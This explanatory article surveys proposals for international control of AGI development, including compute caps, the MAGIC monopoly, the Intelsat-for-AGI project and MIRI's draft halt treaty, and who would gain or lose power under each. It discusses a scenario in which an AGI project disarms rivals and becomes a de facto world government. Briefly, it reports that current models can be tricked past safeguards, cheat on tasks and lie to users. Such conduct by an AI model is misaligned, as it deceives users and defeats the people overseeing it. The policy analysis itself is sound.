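# International control of AGI development: the proposals and who would gain or lose power under them

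## What international control of AGI would mean, and what it would distribute

International control of AGI development means that governments would jointly decide whether anyone may build the most capable artificial intelligence and, if so, who may build it and on what conditions. No such arrangement exists, but researchers, campaigners and panels linked to the United Nations have proposed several since 2023. The proposals include a UN agency that certifies AI developers, a treaty that forbids the most advanced work, and a single laboratory owned by a group of states. One objection raised against all of them is that whoever ran the arrangement would keep the power it gave them.

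### The terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Some definitions are stricter than others, so a rule that takes effect "at AGI" would take effect at a different date under each one. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a strict definition. It is a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Under its definition, AGI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. A system that matched a good lawyer but cost more would not count. The proposal's draft treaty leaves doubtful cases to an expert committee. That committee would hold real power, since its finding would start a five-year period for replacing the treaty's interim terms with permanent ones.

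Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt. American official documents may use the term for any AI, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new usage includes systems that no halt treaty would restrict, such as a chatbot that drafts routine letters.

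Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, so which systems count changes with every major release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines it as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. Other definitions use dangerous capabilities or the amount of computation used in training, and some sceptics consider the term hype. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists all of these views and concludes that the question is unsettled. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold, which keeps the definition current but gives inspectors no set quantity to measure.

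An inspector can count the computation used to train an AI model. A modern model is a network of simple processing units, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains its weights as the numbers that set the strength of each connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are more or less the model, so anyone who holds the file can run, copy and alter it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

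### Why the proposals aim at chips

To build a model, a developer needs data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares these as possible points of control and finds computing power the easiest to govern.

Large-scale computing is hard to hide. Pre-training, the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a leading model, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. OpenAI's computing fleet had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. But Sastry and colleagues concede that a state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and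 that finding the building does not reveal what runs in it.

Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Ideas are harder to control, because anyone can copy an algorithm almost for free once researchers publish it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips can also be counted and their speed measured, but there is no good unit for talent.

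Few firms make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to fabricate the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the fast memory that AI chips need comes from three major suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. A handful of governments could therefore put conditions on nearly all new supply.

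The case for acting before training rather than after rests mostly on how much hardware it takes to train a model and how little it takes to run or store one. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The weights of the top openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

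A serious weakness of compute as a control point is that the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10<sup>25</sup> operations because a dangerous model would need ten times as many. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that model fits under the cap in a little over two years. If it improves sixtyfold, the model fits within seven months. The regime then has to either lower the cap, and eventually monitor small clusters as well as large ones, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some research restrictions, and mentions regular interviews with researchers as one way to enforce them.

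A cap on the main training run would also miss improvements made by refining a model after that run or by using more computation when the model is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains made during 2025 to these two methods. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates devices that would let inspectors verify what chips are doing as feasible in principle, though some are more mature than others.

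Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the risks of their own approach. Whoever held a registry of every large cluster, and the means to stop one, could use them for purposes unrelated to safety. They recommended exempting small-scale computing and adding procedural safeguards to the controls.

### Degrees of control

"International control" covers anything from an annual meeting to a world monopoly. The table lists forms of control from weakest to strongest. Each row describes a pure type, but actual proposals mix them.

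| Degree | What the international body does | What a company could no longer do | What a government could no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Brings governments together to talk | No change | No change |
| Observatory | Gathers evidence and publishes assessments | Keep large training runs or accidents secret, if reporting is compulsory | Withhold what it knows about AI work on its territory, if reporting is compulsory |
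| Certification | Checks developers or national regulators against common standards | Sell uncertified systems in member states | Admit uncertified systems to its market |
| Licensing | Grants or refuses permission in advance | Start a large training run, or release the result, without a licence | Approve its own companies' projects alone |
| Halt | Forbids AI above a set level to everyone, itself included | Train a more capable model on any terms | Run a secret or military programme, or turn inspectors away |
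| Monopoly | Builds the most advanced AI itself and forbids others to | Train such models except as the body's contractor | Build such AI outside the shared project |

The forum already exists as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first session in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses it alongside that summer's other summits. Bodies with the next few degrees of control have been proposed since at least 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* outlined a scientific commission, a governance agency and two research bodies. The difficulties it identified grow with the degree of control. The commission would face scientific uncertainty and politicisation, while the agency would first have to get states to join.

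Licensing restricts companies more than certification does, because a company needs a licence before it can start building. Without a certificate, it can still build its system, use it internally and sell it in countries outside the scheme. Current American policy is far from licensing. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

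Under the halt Barnett describes, companies could still run and sell existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous, and could train small or narrow ones. They could not exceed the compute threshold or keep large clusters outside monitored data centres. Governments would give up more than companies in one respect, because each would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. That raises the difficult question of how to handle military sites.

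Neither a halt nor a monopoly lets an outside company train a frontier model. But under a monopoly one organisation has the more capable system and its leaders can use it, while under a halt nobody has it. That is why monopoly ranks above halt, although a halt forbids more.

The degrees of control also overlap in practice. Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as stopping it, namely a record of where the chips are and some way to verify what they do. A body set up to license training runs would therefore already have most of the infrastructure needed for a halt. Whether it could impose stricter controls would depend on its charter and on who votes.

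### What an arrangement distributes

Any of these arrangements divides up four things. Decision rights are the power to decide what anyone builds, who may use it and how the rules change. Access is the ability to use the systems, which may mean a paid service, early use before release, or possession of the weights. Economic gains include profits, tax revenue and cheaper goods. Burdens and risks include paying membership fees, accepting inspections, agreeing not to build a national AI industry, and being harmed if something goes wrong. That harm could also reach countries that never joined.

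An international AGI project could share its profits and access to its models widely while leaving control to a few members, although people often discuss all three together as "sharing AI". For example, sixty countries could found a joint laboratory and agree that nobody else may build AGI. The laboratory could pay its profits to all sixty in proportion to population and give each the same access to its models, while three of them hold all the votes. A poor member with 100 million people would receive a large payment every year and an excellent AI service, but it could not vote against training a model that it considers dangerous. If the three decided to cut the payment, it could not vote against that either, and by then it would have no AI industry to fall back on.

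The Forethought proposal has a milder form of the same split. It reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries that agree to stop training frontier models, with half divided equally among them and half by population. It also offers them cheap, restricted access to the project's models. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone, although the most important ones would need wider agreement. A country could therefore give up training frontier models in return for income and access, but have almost no say in how the project is run.

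A treaty to halt AGI development could give every state an equal vote but no new profits, because nobody would be building the systems that might earn them. The countries and firms that were ahead would still lose the most.

### Who decides now

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, currently decide whether to train more capable models, subject to national law. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot, which answer to the Chinese government. American rules for frontier models are largely voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting with the companies in August 2026 produced a framework that the government has kept private. In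 September, six companies signed a one-page accord that Basu describes as industry self-regulation. The European Union regulates models sold there, wherever they are developed, but most governments have no say in what the developers train next. The US government intends to keep international bodies out of these decisions. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the American delegation's remarks.

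This is already a narrow group, and none of its members was elected to the position. But they can lose it if a rival trains a better model, investors withdraw, or a legislature changes the law. An international body with the powers in the lower half of the table could prevent some of these changes by forbidding the rival's model and overriding the legislature. This danger is usually called entrenchment, an advantage that lasts because those who hold it can block the changes that would end it. Advocates of control also take the danger seriously. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, rate the risk that a halt would lock in a bad outcome as middling. They give the same rating to the present light-touch approach and rate the risk from a race by the US government for sole control as high. The dispute is therefore over whether international control would take power over AGI from a few people or give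 it permanently to a different few.

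## The case for a single international project

A world monopoly on AGI development is the strongest form of control anyone has proposed, and its supporters mostly start by arguing that competition discourages caution. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and one that pauses to check its work loses customers and staff to the others, so even executives who fear the technology have a reason to hurry. If the law allowed only one organisation to do the work, that organisation could pause for six months without a rival overtaking it.

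### From racing to monopoly

Ian Hogarth, a British investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, brought this argument to a wide audience in April 2023 with a *Financial Times* article, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). He objected that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth, with no democratic oversight. Research for the 2021 edition of a yearly survey he co-writes had found fewer than 100 people at the leading laboratories working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. They made up 2% of staff at DeepMind and about 7% at OpenAI. At Anthropic, where Hogarth held a small stake, the figure was 42%, but he still thought the company was locked in the same race. These numbers are old, and a head count is a poor measure of safety. But the Anthropic case supports his point better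 than the low figures do, because the company's large commitment to safety had not taken it out of the race.

Hogarth's remedy was a thought experiment called the Island. Researchers could legally try to build superintelligence only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Nothing could leave the Island for commercial use until it was provably safe. Narrow AI tools would remain under ordinary regulation, as new medicines do. His precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which takes the profit motive out of research by putting it under an intergovernmental body. But CERN offers no model for the worldwide ban the Island would need. Its members pooled their money for the world's largest collider, and any country that can afford a bigger one is free to build it.

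William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project, thinks AI systems may at some point take over the research that improves AI, after which progress could become extremely fast. He argues that being able to pause during this "intelligence explosion", even for a few months, could be hugely valuable. He gives one reason in a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*. Once AI systems can do research, they can supply far more labour for safety work than before, so extra time is worth most just after that point. He thinks people could control AI researchers of roughly human ability, or simply pay them, even if the systems' aims differed somewhat from what people intended.

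Suppose two companies are a month apart in developing AGI. If the leader spends three months on safety work, it falls two months behind. A monopolist whose nearest rival is a year behind could spend the same three months and still be nine months ahead. But a monopoly that leaves out a capable rival can spend only as much time on safety work as its lead over that rival before it falls behind.

A monopolist with that much time would also have a great deal of power, and MacAskill wants several governments to share it. He and Rose Hadshar explain why in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and by default the project's governing board would have the final say. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board's systems might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other military power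 before anyone could respond. The project would then be a world government in practice. They consider this possible but don't predict it, since nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such an explosion would be. If it did happen, they would want a group of democracies in charge, because each member would fear being overpowered by the others and demand checks, and the rest could oppose any government that turned authoritarian.

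They think a private company is the developer least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. By the same reasoning, a consortium of governments would be harder to stop than one government, since it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer adversaries. An international project would therefore divide control among its members but also make it harder for outsiders to resist them.

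MacAskill and Hadshar would limit control to democracies partly because they doubt that the United States would accept a global vote. They also calculate that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part. The calculation is a weak argument for leaving most of the world out, because it measures how many moral views are heard and gives little indication of whether people without a vote could protect their interests.

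### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, turned an idea close to Hogarth's Island into a design for an institution. MAGIC would be the only body permitted to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues think auditing a finished model is too late, because its abilities may grow quickly during training. They conclude that someone must watch the training and be able to abort it, and that this requires giving one central facility a monopoly and banning advanced AI development everywhere else.

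The need for constant oversight does not by itself justify a monopoly, because a licensing agency could also put inspectors inside company laboratories and let them stop a training run. The case for a monopoly further depends on the argument about racing, which is that companies under inspection would still push as hard as the inspectors allowed.

MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Its exclusivity depends on a limit on training compute, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In one version of the scheme, national authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a lower threshold and prohibit those above a higher one by default.

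Each signatory would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block training runs over the limit, and signatories would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. That seems optimistic. Google both sells cloud computing and trains frontier models, so it would be policing itself, and a military data centre would have no outside provider to block its runs. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on verification between states.

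Members would back up the ban with chip controls. They would keep a directory of AI chips, tighten their control of the supply chain, and refuse to export the chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power for a leading model at the time. They accept that better algorithms would make any fixed limit less effective, so they propose lowering it over time, which would bring more organisations under the ban.

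Researchers at the facility would put safety before speed. They would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best system in 2023, and look for designs that are easier to understand and have firm limits on what they can do. Their first goal would be a provably safe model that matches existing abilities. MAGIC would build something slightly more capable only after reaching that goal, and if the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little evidence that such designs work. They also expect safe systems to be less capable and less attractive to buyers than unsafe ones, a "safety tax" that is their reason for wanting MAGIC to have no competitors.

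Publishing safety research could be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller opaque model, anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models might get a far more powerful system. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from its own member countries.

MAGIC would also be one of the most secure sites on Earth. Its computers would be isolated from the internet, and biometric locks and patrols would protect the site. Scientists would work in separate compartments and submit to background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The paper provides no protected way for a scientist to report that MAGIC was taking unacceptable risks.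 It suggests a neutral location such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large secrets can be kept. The US military concealed the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that centralised, secret research may be slow, because many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. A network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, would reduce this problem but would be harder to guard.

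MAGIC would be open to every state that accepted the ban, possibly with the United States and China as early champions. It would first build narrow systems for scientific tasks such as finding medical treatments, and could share the results with every member at almost no extra cost. If its systems proved safe enough, it would move on to general-purpose AI able to automate much of the economy. Members would share the gains "equitably", but the paper gives no formula for dividing them and no voting rule.

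Open membership conflicts with secrecy, since every additional country brings more people who might leak or steal the research. Hausenloy and colleagues would let all states join the ban but admit only selected scientists to the advanced research, weighing expertise, conflicts of interest, security and national balance. Most member states would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI without seeing the work done on their behalf. Hausenloy and colleagues expect economic benefits and greater safety to make that worthwhile.

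Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries where most advanced development happens would impose national bans, which would later form the basis of a treaty. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil, combines MAGIC with a global compute cap and promises "democratic oversight". Innovation could go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

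### A "CERN for AI" without the monopoly

The phrase "CERN for AI" caught on, but people who used it usually left out the ban that Hogarth and the MAGIC paper had attached to the idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for one, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, drew up a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. The blueprint presents the project as a way to catch up, by giving top researchers the resources and freedom to build AI that people can trust.

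On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced a somewhat similar project, the European Future AI Lab, describing it in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) as a public-private effort to advance sovereign European research. Seven countries are taking part, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years on top of publicly funded computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027. It aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so it adds a competitor rather than removing all of them, as MAGIC would.

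Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also spoken in favour of an international CERN for AI. His formal proposal of July 2026 is more modest. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he asked for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch and might coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if it found major risks.

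Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a joint project has attracted little real support mainly because it lacks a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) addresses part of this problem by delaying any monopoly until near the end. It proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, with a pilot project as its second phase. Investment would then grow gradually in light of the pilot, the partnership would gain a monopoly by absorbing the remaining projects, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

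### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is the most detailed of these plans, and he says that this detail almost guarantees errors in the specifics. He named it after the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) bases the plan on the idea that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions. The United States would run everything else.

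The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei and might get its shares at a discount in return for providing chip factories. China could also buy shares, but MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

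The founders would finance the project in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and 10% would be reserved for countries that accept the rules without joining. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy shares and receive profits, but only countries would vote. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI, when to release a model and which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes.

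The project would contract out development to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance and making it easier to build power plants and data centres. Companies that won contracts would get more money and computing power than they could raise alone, while those that lost could continue their research only on the project's terms.

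MacAskill would put half of the computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. He also wants kill switches that every founder could use, and model weights split among them, in case the United States seized the project after building AGI. The draft treaty at the end of his note omits both of these safeguards, as well as the main text's rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to any major decision. The draft is a plain-language sketch, and the omissions may well be accidental, but all three provisions were meant to restrain the strongest member.

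The draft treaty bans less than MAGIC does. A member could train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if the project approved and if overseers could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill gives the reasoning in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which criticises earlier proposals, including his own, for banning helpful abilities along with dangerous ones. He would give the project a monopoly only over training runs that are both very large and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technology such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build powerful systems for forecasting, policy analysis or negotiation, and governments could reward them with grants, prizes or advance purchase commitments.

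MacAskill thinks officials could enforce this because only a handful of companies can afford runs of that size. The project could test each model at intervals during training or place its own supervisors in the company, and violators could face prison. He concedes that the rules might miss some dangerous abilities, and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a forbidden one. Overseers would also have to decide when a programming assistant had become good enough at AI research to be forbidden, which would be difficult because AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments, and companies want to sell models that are good at both.

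Countries that did not join could be "in good standing" if they trained no models above the limit without permission and did not attack members. Besides their share of the profits and access to models, they could trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. A country that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade with members. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing.

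All of these terms would be interim, lasting until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to design better institutions once they have had longer to think and can use advanced AI to help.

### Why the United States might join

MacAskill's main argument to Washington is that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". It would create a monopoly that the United States largely controls, and other countries would pay part of the cost. Allies would also supply scientists who might refuse to work on a purely American project, and some American researchers might accept strict security rules more readily under an international one. The United States would get advanced chips first, and its partners could agree to withhold supplies from countries outside the arrangement.

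Allies could also make threats. The Netherlands could hold back the lithography machines that chipmakers need. A group of countries could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or build a rival, as Europeans did in aircraft when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. He wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, because they would have more bargaining power together.

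MacAskill admits that governments today would not come close to considering many of these threats. His case for them assumes a future in which leaders believe that AGI is close and that superintelligence will soon follow. Allies would then fear losing all power to whoever built it first, and might take risks that now look absurd. If American leaders expected AI to matter only about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost would be the better argument. MacAskill thinks this milder outlook is more likely, but that it makes an international project less likely. An American government that rejects global governance, as the current one does, would have to change its mind first.

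He thinks the threats may not need to be very credible because the plan would require so little of the United States, which would keep control of the vast majority of decisions. That makes the plan easier for American presidents to accept, but it also limits how far the plan can serve his other main aim of stopping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

### The alternatives MacAskill compared

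MacAskill judges an international project against three other ways of building AGI.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages of an international project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | More limits on any one country and less risk of an AI-backed dictatorship; more legitimacy; a better chance of formal benefit sharing; possibly a larger lead, with more room to pause and less pressure to build dangerous weapons | More bureaucracy, so the project might fall behind or make disastrous mistakes; more participants, which makes secrets harder to keep |
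| Private companies under regulation | A better chance of a monopoly, with less racing and more time to manage risks; possibly better security | More centralised, with a higher risk of abuse of power and less innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less exposed to a Security Council deadlock | Weaker legitimacy; a greater chance that China stays out, with the danger of a race or a conflict |

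His tentative verdict is that the international project is the best feasible option. His main worry is that regulated private development might be better, because a joint project might make worse decisions and would concentrate more power. He has grown more doubtful since he first wrote the proposal, and now gives more weight to the possibility that the speed-up from AI doing AI research will be fairly mild and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If both are true, a monopoly would offer little, because extra time would be less necessary and competition less harmful. Forethought says most of the series comes from a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue further.

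The comparison covers only ways of building AGI. MacAskill does not include a treaty under which nobody builds it.

### Where the two designs disagree

Both designs concentrate the most dangerous work in one project, but they gain time in different ways. MAGIC tries to include every country, so its researchers could take as long as they needed if the worldwide ban held. Intelsat for AGI starts with nine countries and may never include China, so its members would have to stay far enough ahead of outsiders to be able to stop development. A secret Chinese project would break the ban that MAGIC depends on, while MacAskill's Intelsat plan already allows for rivals.

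The difference in membership affects the pace. Hausenloy and colleagues want an immediate stop outside MAGIC and slow, step-by-step work inside it, with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher, and he wants the much larger training runs to start fairly soon. He acknowledges that this would speed up AI development, but says he would gladly accept earlier AGI if the developers gained more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start. But Hogarth admired CERN because it had no profit motive, whereas Intelsat for AGI would give the monopoly shareholders who expect a return. They might object to a long pause even if the project had no competitors.

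The two proposals also differ on whether to build superintelligence. MacAskill's project "eventually builds superintelligence", and much of his design concerns who would control it. Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as careful stewardship rather than absolute prohibition, and they would allow powerful general-purpose systems once MAGIC could show that such systems were controllable. They set no date for that and make no commitment to go further. If MAGIC could never show this, it would never build those systems, and its monopoly would amount to an indefinite halt.

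## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence

Supporters of a halt say that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, so they want a treaty that bans every company, government and joint project from building superintelligence until someone does. They don't think an international laboratory with a more representative governing board would help, because its engineers would have the same methods as everyone else.

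### Why nobody should build it yet

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper bases its case on how little developers understand the models they make. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody can say with confidence why a model made a given choice, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have also failed at much easier problems than controlling a superintelligence. Users can trick leading models into giving answers that the developers tried to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users. With a superintelligence, people might not live to learn from the first serious failure.

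Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure is shaky because it summarises opinions about something that has never happened. But even a much lower chance of everyone dying would justify caution.

MacAskill and others who prefer an international project expect AI systems to do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to gamble on that. An early AGI might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either an AI that already shared their aims or a way to get useful work out of one that did not. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether to rely on AI for this research. If people can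 control AI researchers of roughly human ability, halting development before such systems exist would deprive safety research of the best help available.

A halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

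### What the draft would forbid

The draft treaty is meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. It restricts computing power and research, and its rules on training depend on the size of the run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer discloses its code and data and uses only methods on an approved list; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
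| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP spent refining a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

A Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized language model would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. The upper limit is the same as MAGIC's, but no central laboratory would be free to exceed it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

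Members would have to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. In practice they perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore complete a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

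Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would monitor the facilities with cameras and power meters, and might require slow connections between chips, which allow a model to run but make it hard to train one. The treaty gives members 120 days to bring all their clusters into declared facilities, but an appendix allows two years for tracking down the smallest clusters, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic.

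The draft treaty restricts research because a compute cap weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold. Without limits on such research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Some of this work would be prohibited, and members could not fund, teach or publish it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor.

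They also rely on insiders to report cheating. Members would have to protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and treat any non-disclosure agreement that silenced them as void. MAGIC's scientists, by contrast, would face prison for breaking such agreements.

By default, countries that stayed outside could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The member would not need permission, but the treaty's governing council would review the action afterwards. The draft rules out annexation and regime change.

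### A council of two

The Executive Council would start with the United States and China as its only members and could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without both countries, and that an agreement is quicker to change when few parties have to approve the changes. Speed matters because a new training method could make the limits obsolete within months.

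Both members of the council would have to agree to any new decision, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten or loosen the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The council could also amend the treaty for everyone. The treaty's other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote.

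The need for consensus also protects the two council members from each other. China could not order an inspection of a suspicious American site, or obtain a ruling that the United States had broken the treaty, unless the United States agreed. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their intelligence services to run their own checks.

A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. South Korea, for instance, could leave only by giving up much of its chip industry, and members could still attack any dangerous AI project it started afterwards. It is hard to see who would enforce these terms against the United States or China.

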